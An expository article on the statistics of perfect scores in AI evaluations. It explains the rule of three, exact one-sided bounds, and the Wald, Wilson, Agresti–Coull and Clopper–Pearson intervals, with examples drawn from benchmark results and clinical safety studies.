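# Confidence intervals and the rule of three for evaluations with perfect scores: what 1,000 correct answers establish

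## Pass/fail evaluations that record no failures

A pass/fail evaluation of an AI model consists of a set of questions, the model's answers, and a mark of right or wrong for each answer. The model's score is the share of answers that are right. Any wrong answers give a first estimate of how often the model fails. With a perfect score, there are no failures to count, so the model may never fail on questions of this kind, or it may fail occasionally but happened not to during the test.

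When an evaluation records no failures, statisticians calculate how large the failure rate could be before a perfect result would be surprising, and report that figure as an upper limit. The best-known shortcut, the rule of three, divides three by the number of questions, so 1,000 correct answers out of 1,000 put the limit at about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Interpreting the limit is harder than calculating it, because its meaning depends on what "failure rate" and "95% confidence" mean and on how the questions were chosen.

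### A thousand questions from a generator

A question generator is a program that writes questions by filling the blanks in a template. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used nine templates for school arithmetic, each with roughly 100,000 possible questions. In one, a person sees a large fish with remoras, which are smaller fish, attached to it. The program picks the person's name, the kind of fish, its length in feet, the number of remoras and their length in inches. The model must then calculate the remoras' combined length as a percentage of the large fish's length.

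Suppose an analyst draws 1,000 questions at random from a generator like this, asks a model each one once, and finds all 1,000 answers correct.

Each trial is one question, answered once and marked once. The failure rate, p, is the probability that the model fails on one input drawn from a stated distribution, which here means one question from this generator. A trial's result is random because the generator picks the question at random and because the model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another. Kim and colleagues include both sources of randomness by defining p as the probability of a wrong answer on each possible question, averaged over all the questions the generator can produce.

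The trials are independent if, for a fixed p, knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Drawing each question separately at random and asking it in a new conversation comes close to guaranteeing this. Results on questions that come in related groups may not be independent, so those questions need separate treatment.

With a fixed p and independent trials, the number of failures in n trials follows the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k failures is

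C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. For a zero-failure run, an evaluation of n trials with no recorded failure, k is 0 and most of the formula drops away. The same result follows directly. The model gets one question right with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n in a row with probability

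(1 − p)^n.

A model that fails on one question in 1,000 makes one mistake per 1,000 questions on average, but its chance of answering all 1,000 correctly is still 0.999^1000, or 36.8%. Its chance of making exactly one mistake is also 36.8%, and its chance of making two or more is 26.4%.

| Failure rate | Failures expected in 1,000 questions | Chance of a zero-failure run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.004% |
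| 1 in 500 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 99.0% |

The top row shows that a model that fails on one question in a hundred has almost no chance of a perfect run. The lower rows show that the test is much worse at distinguishing between models that fail less often. Engineers call a system "five-nines" reliable if it works 99.999% of the time and "three-nines" reliable if it works 99.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues point out that over a million queries, the first fails 10 times and the second 1,000 times. Yet the five-nines model is only about 2.7 times as likely to answer 1,000 questions without a failure.

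One might worry that the binomial model is too simple here, because real models do not fail evenly. In a template about a juggler's coloured balls, Kim and colleagues traced about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b-low (a small OpenAI model at its low-effort setting) to questions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. But unevenness of this sort does no harm to the formula, provided that each question is a fresh random draw. Compare a model that always fails on one particular question in every 1,000 and never on the others with a model that slips at random, once in 1,000 attempts, on any question whatever. Before the draw, each has a 0.1% chance of failing the next trial, and each has a 36.8% chance of a perfect run. (If the first model faces 1,000 different questions from a pool of 100,000, with no repeats, the figure is 36.6%.)

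### The score and the failure rate

Barring marking errors, the score of 100% is a settled fact about 1,000 answers. The failure rate is the model's rate over every question the generator can produce, which for a template of the size above includes about 99,000 that the model was not asked. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) makes the same distinction between the observed average on a benchmark and the theoretical average over a "question universe" from which its questions might have been drawn, and recommends focusing on the theoretical average.

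Two models can therefore have the same score but different failure rates. Kim and colleagues estimated failure rates with a sampling method that seeks out the questions a model tends to fail, counting a trial as a failure when the majority vote of 16 answers was wrong. On the remora template, the estimated rate was 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b-low and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics. Both models are more than 99.9% accurate, but the second fails 2.4 times as often as the first. At those rates, the first model would answer all of 1,000 questions correctly 77.6% of the time, and the second 54.1% of the time. If each model were tested on its own random draw of 1,000 questions, both would score 100% about four times in ten.

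For some other pairs of model and template, failures were too rare to measure within the budget. Kim and colleagues sensibly left these pairs out of their results and described the failure rate as potentially non-zero instead of entering a zero.

A failure rate also means little without a specified input distribution. The same model will have a different p if the generator produces longer numbers or clumsier wording, and the inputs the model receives in use may differ from the generator's in ways nobody has listed.

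### Perfect scores on published benchmarks

This matters because perfect scores have become common on older benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. One example is AIME 2025, the 2025 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for high-school students. Kim and colleagues report perfect scores on it for GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro, and 99.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

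The developers' own tables mostly confirm this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports 100.0% for GPT-5.2 Thinking without tools and the same for the larger GPT-5.2 Pro, which also scored 100.0% on a second competition, the February 2025 round of HMMT. But in Google DeepMind's table, Gemini 3 Pro reaches 100.0% only when it can run code, and scores 95.0% without tools. For the purpose of estimating a failure rate, Gemini 3 Pro with code and Gemini 3 Pro without tools are two different systems.

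How many answers stand behind a perfect AIME score? Sources differ on the number of problems. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a paper on error bars for small benchmarks, give 15. The benchmark page *AIME 2025* lists 30. The evaluation company Vals AI supplies the explanation: one examination has 15 questions, and there are two versions a year. So the full 2025 set has 30 problems. (No single pass through 30 problems can yield 99.8%, since one wrong answer already brings the score down to 96.7%. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 must average over repeated attempts.)

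A perfect score on 30 problems is weak evidence of a low failure rate. A model that fails on one such problem in 50 would get all 30 right 54.5% of the time, and a model that fails on one in 20 would do so 21.5% of the time. Even these figures are generous to the benchmark, because they treat the 30 problems as random draws from a larger supply of similar problems. They are actually the problems that the competition set that year, so a reader who wants to apply the binomial model has to imagine the question universe to which they belong. The running example uses a generator to avoid this difficulty, since its distribution is explicit and anyone can draw from it again.

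By autumn 2026 the field had largely moved on from AIME 2025, which Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, lists under "Legacy Evaluations" on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Newer tests also produce perfect scores, and one from November 2026 shows how much depends on what counts as a failure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts, such as one to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. All five scored 100% when a family counted as passed if at least one attempt succeeded, but they averaged 85.8% when every attempt had to succeed.

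So the perfect score there was recorded even though a few per cent of the answers were wrong. Kelly and colleagues also kept a seed prompt only if at least one model in a panel of five had failed it at least once in four tries, so the prompts are not a random sample of easy questions. That is a sensible way to build a test that finds weaknesses, but the failure rates then describe prompts chosen partly because they caused trouble. A reader who sees "100%" in a table needs to know what one trial was and what counted as failing it.

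### Estimates, intervals and what 95% refers to

For 1,000 correct answers, the obvious point estimate (a single best value) of the failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials, 0/1,000, or zero. This estimate is reasonable because the probability of a perfect run, (1 − p)^1000, is highest when the failure rate p is zero. But it implies that the model never fails, which is hard to believe, and the table above shows that a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would explain the result almost as well.

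A confidence interval gives a range of values instead of a single estimate. The usual method, which adds and subtracts a margin of error from the estimate, fails after a perfect score because the calculated margin is zero. The choice of method therefore matters more here than for a score of 80%.

Every method has a stated confidence level, most often 95%, which is the share of repeated studies in which its interval is supposed to contain the true value. Coverage is the share in which the interval actually contains it, and this can differ from the confidence level. Bowyer and colleagues measured the difference by simulation, which let them set the true accuracy and check every interval against it. They drew 100 true accuracies between 0 and 1, generated 200 artificial evaluations for each at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and computed intervals for all 80,000. With 100 questions,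 the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over many true accuracies, and coverage can be better or worse at any particular one, which is a reason for care when the rates of interest are near 0 or 1.

Confidence intervals can also be two-sided or one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval has a lower and an upper end, and it normally splits the permitted 5% of misses equally, with 2.5% for true values below the interval and 2.5% for true values above it. A one-sided interval for a failure rate runs from zero up to a bound and allots the whole 5% to true rates above that bound. The one-sided interval is usually better for deciding whether a model is safe to use, because the concern is that the model fails more often than expected, not less. After a run with no failures, the lower end is zero in either case. But the upper end of an evenly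 split two-sided 95% interval is a one-sided 97.5% bound, which is higher than the one-sided 95% bound from the same data. Two analysts can therefore correctly report different 95% limits for the same 1,000 answers.

The 95% describes how the method performs over repeated studies. The most common error is to read it as the probability that this model's failure rate is below the bound, and Bowyer and colleagues note how often people make this mistake.

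The 95% confidence level applies to all runs of an evaluation taken together, and the method can be right much less often among the perfect runs. For example, a model with a true failure rate of 0.4% gets through 1,000 questions without a failure in 1.8% of runs. In those runs, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound is just under 0.3%, which is too low. Every other run has at least one failure, which puts the bound above 0.4%, so the interval contains the true rate. The method is therefore right in 98.2% of all runs, more than the required 95%, but in none of the perfect ones. For a model with a true rate of 0.1%, it is right in every perfect run.

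An analyst who sees a perfect run does not know what kind of model produced it. If 99 of every 100 models tested fail at a rate of 0.4% and one fails at 0.1%, about 83% of all perfect runs would come from the worse kind. The bound would then hold in only 17% of perfect runs, even though the method achieves its stated coverage for both kinds of model. If more of the models tested had low failure rates, that figure could be close to 100%. The analyst cannot tell from the 1,000 answers which mix of models this one came from, so giving a probability that its failure rate lies below some limit requires an assumption about which failure rates were plausible before the test.

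## The exact upper bound and the rule of three

An analyst can calculate the upper bound on a failure rate without assuming which rates were plausible before the test. The calculation uses only the probability of a run with no failures, (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of questions.

### Deriving the exact bound

That probability falls as p rises. For a one-sided bound with 95% confidence, the analyst looks for the rate at which it has dropped to 5%:

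(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking the nth root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), and therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The exact upper bound is the largest failure rate that a perfect run does not exclude at the chosen confidence level. For n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.2991%, or about one failure in 334 questions. A model with a higher failure rate would produce a perfect run less than 5% of the time.

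### From the exact bound to 3/n

Few people can take a thousandth root in their heads. Logarithms turn the problem into a division. The natural logarithm of both sides of the first equation is

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.9957.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. (At p = 0.003 it is −0.0030045.) Putting −p in its place gives n × p ≈ 2.9957, and rounding 2.9957 up to 3 gives the rule of three:

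p ≈ 3/n.

3/n is always larger than the exact bound because both approximations err upward. Rounding adds 0.14% of the bound at any sample size. The other approximation adds roughly 150%/n, which is large for ten trials but negligible for a thousand.

| Trials without a failure | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three | Excess, as a share of the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.89% | 30% | 15.89% |
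| 30 | 9.50% | 10% | 5.23% |
| 100 | 2.951% | 3% | 1.65% |
| 300 | 0.9936% | 1% | 0.64% |
| 1,000 | 0.2991% | 0.3% | 0.29% |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% | 0.16% |

At 1,000 questions, the two figures differ by less than one failure per 100,000 questions, which is far smaller than any uncertainty about how the questions were chosen. The rule is unusable with very few trials. After two trials, it gives 150%, which is not a possible failure rate, while the exact bound is 77.6%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule for more than 30 trials, but points out that even at 20 trials it gives 15%, compared with an exact bound of 14%.

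The exact bound is the zero-failure case of the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, which applies the same reasoning to any number of failures. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, showed that none of the other popular frequentist methods (those justified by their performance over repeated studies) leads to 3/n. They also reject extending the rule to treat three as a "reasonable" upper limit for the number of events in a future sample. One reason for caution is that a model with a failure rate of 0.3%, roughly the upper bound after a perfect run of 1,000, would make more than three mistakes in its next 1,000 questions about 35% of the time.

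### Other confidence levels, and a single failure

The same derivation works at any confidence level. If the analyst accepts a probability α that the bound falls below the true error rate, the exact bound is 1 − α^(1/n) and the approximation is −ln(α)/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a 2004 note for clinical researchers, prefers the general formula to the rule of three because the right level for a small early trial may not be 95%.

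| Confidence level | Approximate bound | Exact bound for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, one-sided | 2.30/n | 0.230% |
| 95%, one-sided | 3.00/n | 0.299% |
| 95%, two-sided (upper end) | 3.69/n | 0.368% |
| 99%, one-sided | 4.61/n | 0.459% |

Going from 90% to 99% confidence doubles the bound. Accepting the larger bound is a fairly easy way to be more careful, compared with doubling the number of questions to keep the bound where it was.

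An analyst who reports several bounds at once needs a larger constant. Suppose an analyst tests ten question generators with 1,000 questions each and reports a 95% bound for each one that produces no failures. Each bound is wrong at most 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong can be as high as 40%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate among the ten bounds. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives the resulting bound as ln(M/α)/n for M categories, which is 0.53% here, and describes it as simple and robust but conservative.

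What if one of the 1,000 answers had been wrong? The analyst would then look for the rate at which the chance of zero or one failure is 5%:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05.

This equation has no simple solution, but for large n the bound is close to 4.74/n. With 1,000 questions, that is about 0.47%, compared with 0.30% for a perfect run. One mistake raises the bound by more than half, while the score falls only from 100% to 99.9%.

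### How many failure-free trials a target needs

An analyst planning a test can run the formula backwards. To bring the 95% bound down to a target rate p₀, the number of trials without a failure must be at least

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀),

rounded up to a whole number. A target of 1% needs 299 trials, and a target of 0.1% needs 2,995. (The rule of three gives 300 and 3,000.) The 1,000 correct answers of the running example are thus more than enough to support a claim of "below 1%", but only about a third of what "below 0.1%" requires.

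These are minimum numbers, and a test of the minimum size allows no failures. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same formula as a stopping rule and calculates how often an event stays absent for the whole run. With a target of 1% and a true rate of 0.5%, the event stays absent only 22.3% of the time, so a model that fails half as often as the target allows would still make at least one mistake in the 299 questions more than three times in four. To have an 80% chance of answering all 299 correctly, it would need a true failure rate of about 0.075%.

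A sample can be too small to meet a target even if every answer is correct. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that sort users' requests in 51 languages. The software acts on a model's answer when the model's confidence clears a threshold, and otherwise passes the request to a person. For each language, the researchers wanted a threshold at which they could be 90% confident that at most 5% of the automatically handled requests were wrong. That takes at least 45 requests without an error (ln 0.1 / ln 0.95 = 44.9). Their procedure started at the strictest threshold, 0.99, and no language had more than 26 requests that cleared it. Because 26 correct answers out of 26 would still have left an upper bound of 8.5% on the error rate, the procedure could not certify a threshold for any language. A second version tested 50 thresholds with a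 Bonferroni correction, which raised the requirement to 122 error-free requests, but each language had only 83 requests in total.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also had too few labelled items for its target of 99% accuracy. It had 250, but a 1% limit on the error rate needs at least 299 at 95% confidence. None of its selection rules that used a bound could certify a threshold. The rule that used only observed accuracy picked thresholds that missed the target in 50% to 65% of the random splits of the data, so certifying no threshold was the better outcome.

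### Why the choice of one side or two comes first

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true error rate on its lower side, which seems to serve no purpose after a perfect run. Moving that 2.5% to the upper side would reduce the reported upper bound from 0.368% to 0.299%.

In June 2004 John Pezzullo added this switch to StatPages' online calculator, *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, which then gave a one-sided interval when the count was zero and a two-sided one when it was between zero and the number of trials. He removed the switch in August 2007, after an exchange with the economist Karl Schlag, because the combined method has less than 95% coverage for some true rates.

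The shortfall is easy to check for 1,000 questions. Take a model whose true failure rate is just above 0.2991%:

- In 5.00% of runs it makes no mistakes. The analyst reports a one-sided bound of 0.2991%, which is too low.
- With one to seven mistakes, the two-sided interval contains the true rate.
- In 1.16% of runs it makes eight or more mistakes, and the whole two-sided interval lies above the true rate. (For eight mistakes, the lower end is 0.346%.)

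The misses add up to 6.16%, so coverage is 93.84%. At a true rate of exactly 0.3% it is 93.87%, and it stays below 95% until the true rate reaches about 0.346%. Using the one-sided bound every time would give 95.0% coverage at 0.3%, and using the two-sided interval every time would give 98.8%. Either policy is fine, but choosing between them after seeing the result can push coverage below 95%, because perfect runs then contribute the full 5% of misses and runs with many failures add some more.

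Physicists call this habit "flip-flopping", a term from Feldman and Cousins's *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*. In their example, a physicist reports a 90% upper limit when a measurement is less than three standard deviations from zero and a two-sided 90% interval when it is more. If the true value is two standard deviations from zero, the intervals miss it 10% of the time on one side and 5% on the other, so they have only 85% coverage. By the same arithmetic, the coverage of 95% intervals would drop to 92.5%. The loss for 1,000 questions is smaller because failures come in whole numbers, and no whole number cuts off exactly 2.5% of runs. Feldman and Cousins also constructed intervals that switch from an upper limit to a two-sided range by a rule fixed in advance, which preserves the coverage.

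A drop from 95% to 93.8% is small, and the analyst can avoid it by deciding before the test which kind of interval to report. Mislabelling the interval makes a bigger difference. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a 2026 clinical report, presents 3/n as the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval and calls it conservative. The upper end of that interval is about 3.69/n, so the reported figure is about 19% too low.

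### From contrast agents to surgery

The rule's origin is unclear. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff, calls it unknown and dates the first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) cite two later papers, a short 1981 article by Louis on confidence intervals "after observing no successes" and a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

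The 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" made the rule popular among doctors. As Winkler and colleagues retell its main example, radiologists had long used a contrast agent (a substance that makes parts of the body show up on a scan) that caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent described 167 patients with no such reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's known risk.

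So the report was no evidence that the new agent was safer. An agent exactly as risky as the old one would get through 167 patients without a serious reaction about 78% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the new agent was no worse would have taken 1,996 patients without a reaction. (A Bayesian analysis that takes the old agent's record into account gives a much lower figure than 1.8%.)

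In 1995 Eypasch and colleagues presented the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for the new keyhole operations. They collected published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. They called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique as the method of choice based on one such series. They described the bound as the "upper limit of the 95% confidence interval" without saying whether the interval was one-sided or two-sided, which may have contributed to the later confusion.

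The rule has since come into use in drug regulation, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which gives an example of its limits. Suppose 6,000 patients take a drug for six months each and none has liver failure. That is 3,000 patient-years, so the bound is one case per 1,000 patient-years. If liver failure normally occurs once per 100,000 patient-years, the trial would not rule out a nearly hundredfold increase in risk.

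### Objections to a simple rule

Winkler and colleagues made a more basic objection: people treat the bound as a cautious estimate and use it in other calculations. They became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. Using that figure as the actual rate, with a prevalence of one in 250,000, gives the baby a less than 2% chance of having the disorder. Using the observed rate of zero instead makes the disorder certain. Assuming a high false-positive rate makes the disorder look less likely, so it is not a cautious choice for a doctor deciding whether to investigate.

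*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding bounds together compounds their pessimism. Suppose a system has ten steps that fail independently, any failed step spoils the result, and each step has passed its own 1,000 trials. Adding the ten bounds of 0.3% gives 3% for the system. But if the system failed 3% of the time, the chance of all ten steps passing every trial would be 0.97^1000, or less than one in ten trillion. The exact bound for the whole system is 0.2991%, the same as for a single step.

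Browne and Eddings, in *Letters to the Editor*, responded to Winkler and colleagues in 2002 with two alternatives for people who do not want to specify a prior. Browne's was 3/(n + 1.7). For small samples, it is much closer to the exact bound than 3/n is. For ten trials, it gives 25.6%, and the exact bound is 25.9%. Its one drawback for safety work is that it is slightly too low for runs of between 4 and about 135 trials, whereas 3/n is never too low.

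Eddings suggested reporting every failure rate that makes the data at least 1/k as probable as the best-fitting rate does, with k typically 8 or 32. After a perfect run, the best-fitting rate is zero, and the exact 95% bound corresponds to k = 20. For 1,000 correct answers, that bound is 0.2991%, a rate that makes the result one-twentieth as probable as a rate of zero does. This comparison concerns only the one result and doesn't rely on repeated studies.

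The reply to Browne objected to "the mindless, uncritical use of simple formulas or rules". It argued that the smaller the sample, the more the analyst has to think about what was known beforehand, and that computers are so widely available that nobody needs a formula for working without one. But the rule is still useful for catching errors, as Browne's own letter shows. The letter misprinted the exact bound as 1 − 0.95^(1/n), with 0.95 in place of 0.05, and the reply had to correct it. For 1,000 questions, the misprinted formula gives 0.005%, which anyone who remembers 3/n can easily see is far too low, by a factor of almost sixty.

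## Approximate intervals when every answer is correct

Few evaluation papers compute the exact bound. Bowyer and colleagues observe that most error bars on language-model scores rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations is roughly normally distributed. That approximation works well for a score of 80% on a large benchmark, but it produces an interval of zero width when the score is perfect. Several other approximations avoid this problem, but some are too optimistic to support a claim that failures are rare.

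### Why the Wald interval and the bootstrap collapse

The Wald interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If p̂ is the observed share of failures, the interval for the failure rate is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

When all 1,000 answers are correct, p̂ is zero, so the square root is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. A larger multiplier would not change the interval, and neither would a million correct answers. The formula uses the variation among answers in one run to estimate how much the score would vary between runs, and here the answers did not vary.

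The bootstrap has the same problem, although it does not use a normal distribution. The analyst draws 1,000 answers at random from the 1,000 recorded ones, putting each back before drawing the next, and calculates the failure rate in the new set. After thousands of repetitions (Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000), the middle 95% of these rates form the interval. But if every recorded answer is correct, so is every answer in every new set, and every failure rate is zero.

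This happens on real benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues computed error bars for a 20-question test of tool use from the software company LangChain, in which a model must spell out strings by calling 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the Wald intervals had zero width, and others extended beyond the possible range of 0% to 100%. With 19 correct answers out of 20, the Wald interval is 85.4% to 104.6%. With 20 out of 20, it is 100% to 100%, while the exact two-sided interval is 83.2% to 100%.

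Because of this collapse, the Wald interval also has the lowest coverage for the most accurate models. A model that fails once in 10,000 questions answers all 1,000 correctly 90.5% of the time, and the interval from 0 to 0 then misses the true failure rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore has a coverage of only 9.5%. For a model that fails once in 1,000 questions, the coverage is 63.2%.

When failures are rare, 1,000 questions can be too few for the central limit theorem, because its accuracy then depends on the expected number of failures rather than the number of questions. The title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper warns against using the theorem with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but the problem can persist well above that. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in the standard review, *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, give an example with a true rate of 0.5%. The coverage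 of the 95% Wald interval climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because an interval based on one failure just reaches 0.5% with 591 trials and falls just short of it with 592, and exactly one failure occurs in about 15% of runs. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 trials and drops to 85.2% at 954. At 1,000 trials it is about 87%.

Brown and colleagues collected the conditions that 11 popular textbooks place on the Wald interval, such as requiring at least five observed successes and five observed failures. A perfect score has no failures, so this rule would stop an analyst from reporting a zero-width interval. Brown and colleagues still considered the rule useless, because coverage is calculated over all runs, including those the rule would discard. They also showed that requiring at least five *expected* failures is not enough, because coverage can still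 fall to 87.5% in large samples.

### Intervals that keep their width

The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, changes one step. Instead of calculating the standard error at the observed rate, it calculates a separate standard error for each candidate rate p, and keeps every p that lies within z standard errors of the observed rate. (For a two-sided 95% interval, z is 1.96 and z² is 3.84.) The limits are the solutions of

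(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n,

which are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

After a run without failures, p̂ is zero and the equation becomes p² = z² × p(1 − p)/n. One solution is p = 0, the lower limit. Dividing by p gives the other:

p = z²/(n + z²).

For 1,000 questions, this is 3.84/1,003.84, or 0.383%. The interval doesn't shrink to zero width because the standard error is calculated from each candidate error rate, such as 0.2%, rather than from the observed rate of zero.

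*LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) used Wilson intervals for a benchmark of Markdown formatting errors. In one deliberately difficult condition, which required the entire response to be inside a code block, several models broke the formatting in all 180 responses, giving a 95% interval of 97.9% to 100% for the failure rate. The calculation for a perfect score is the same, with correct answers counted instead of failures.

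Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, wanted something that students could remember. They noticed that the midpoint of the 95% Wilson interval is almost the same as the observed rate after adding two successes and two failures to the data. Their advice was to add these four imaginary trials and then use the Wald formula. A perfect run of 1,000 turns into 1,002 correct answers out of 1,004, and the upper limit is 0.475%. The general version of the Agresti–Coull interval adds z²/2 successes and z²/2 failures, so that

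ñ = n + z² and p̃ = (number of failures + z²/2)/ñ,

and the interval is p̃ ± z√(p̃(1 − p̃)/ñ). For 1,000 correct answers, p̃ is 0.191% and the upper limit is 0.462%. The lower limit comes out slightly negative, and the analyst replaces it with zero.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution itself. For x failures in n trials, the upper limit of the two-sided interval is the rate at which the chance of x or fewer failures is α/2:

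Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) = α/2, summing over k from 0 to x.

The lower limit is the failure rate at which the chance of x or more failures is α/2, and the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of x or fewer failures is α/2. When x = 0, the chance of x or fewer failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.025 gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/n), the two-sided counterpart of the exact bound derived earlier. For 1,000 questions, the upper limit is 0.368%.

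| Two-sided 95% interval | Upper limit, 0 failures in 20 | Upper limit, 0 failures in 1,000 | Upper limit, 1 failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% | 0% | 0.296% |
| Bootstrap | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 16.8% | 0.368% | 0.556% |
| Wilson | 16.1% | 0.383% | 0.564% |
| Agresti–Coull | 19.0% | 0.462% | 0.624% |

The Wald limit is still too low after one failure. It is 0.296%, which is below even the Clopper–Pearson limit for no failures.

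After 1,000 correct answers, the Clopper–Pearson interval is the shortest of the three usable intervals, although statisticians usually describe it as wide. The Wilson upper limit is 4% higher and the Agresti–Coull upper limit is 25% higher. With no failures, the Wilson interval is shorter than the Clopper–Pearson interval only for tests of up to 45 questions. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found that the Agresti–Coull interval has the greatest expected length of the five intervals they compared.

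### What the simulations tested

Bowyer and colleagues nevertheless recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over Clopper–Pearson. They base this on 80,000 simulated evaluations, and for each one they constructed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds, and the standard errors of the coverage figures were around 0.1 percentage points or less.

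The Wald and bootstrap intervals covered the true accuracy too rarely at every test size, from 3 questions to 100. They were also wider on average than their coverage required. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval had coverage close to the stated level even in the smallest evaluations. The Clopper–Pearson interval covered the true accuracy more often than the stated level, and Bowyer and colleagues call it "overly conservative (too wide) in practice".

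The Wald interval's 92.5% coverage with 100 questions is believable, because Agresti and Coull had already calculated almost the same number without simulation. They averaged the coverage of nominal 95% intervals over all true rates from 0 to 1:

| Trials | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

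These results are a strong reason to avoid the Wald interval and a good reason to use the Wilson interval by default for ordinary scores. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals are equally convenient, since the Python library SciPy computes both with the same command.

But these results are of little use for judging perfect scores on long tests. When true accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they were in both studies, only one in 101 of the 100-question evaluations is perfect, and only 1% of models have a failure rate below 1%, so the average mostly reflects models that are often wrong. Bowyer and colleagues also fixed the accuracy at 50%, 80% and 95%, using 3,000 artificial datasets for each, and found much the same pattern. At the lowest failure rate, 5%, a 30-question test has 1.5 expected failures, not far from the one expected on 1,000 questions for a model that fails once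 in 1,000. However, all of these intervals were two-sided, so an error in one direction could offset an error in the other.

### Guaranteed or average coverage

The disagreement about the Clopper–Pearson interval is about what "95%" should mean. *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* (Agresti and Min, 2001) gives the traditional definition, which requires coverage of at least 95% at every possible true rate. Because failures come in whole numbers, an interval that meets this requirement must have coverage above 95% for most true rates.

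Agresti and Coull thought worst-case coverage was the wrong standard. In their view, most practitioners take a confidence level to describe a method's average performance over many problems with different true rates. Judged that way, the Wilson interval is clearly better than the exact interval. With 100 trials, its coverage is closer to 95% over 96% of the possible rates.

They acknowledged that the two-sided Wilson interval has a narrow dip in coverage near each end of the range, where coverage falls to about 83.8%, and that the dip does not go away as the number of trials grows. For 1,000 questions, it lies just below a failure rate of 0.0177%, or about one failure in 5,700 questions. A model with that rate makes at least one mistake in 16.2% of runs, and even one mistake puts the whole interval above the true rate. With 100 trials, coverage is below 90% for only 0.2% of possible rates,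 but those rates are right next to 0% and 100%, where one would expect to find models that get perfect scores. These errors are at least cautious, since the interval makes the model look worse than it is, and they never happen after a perfect run.

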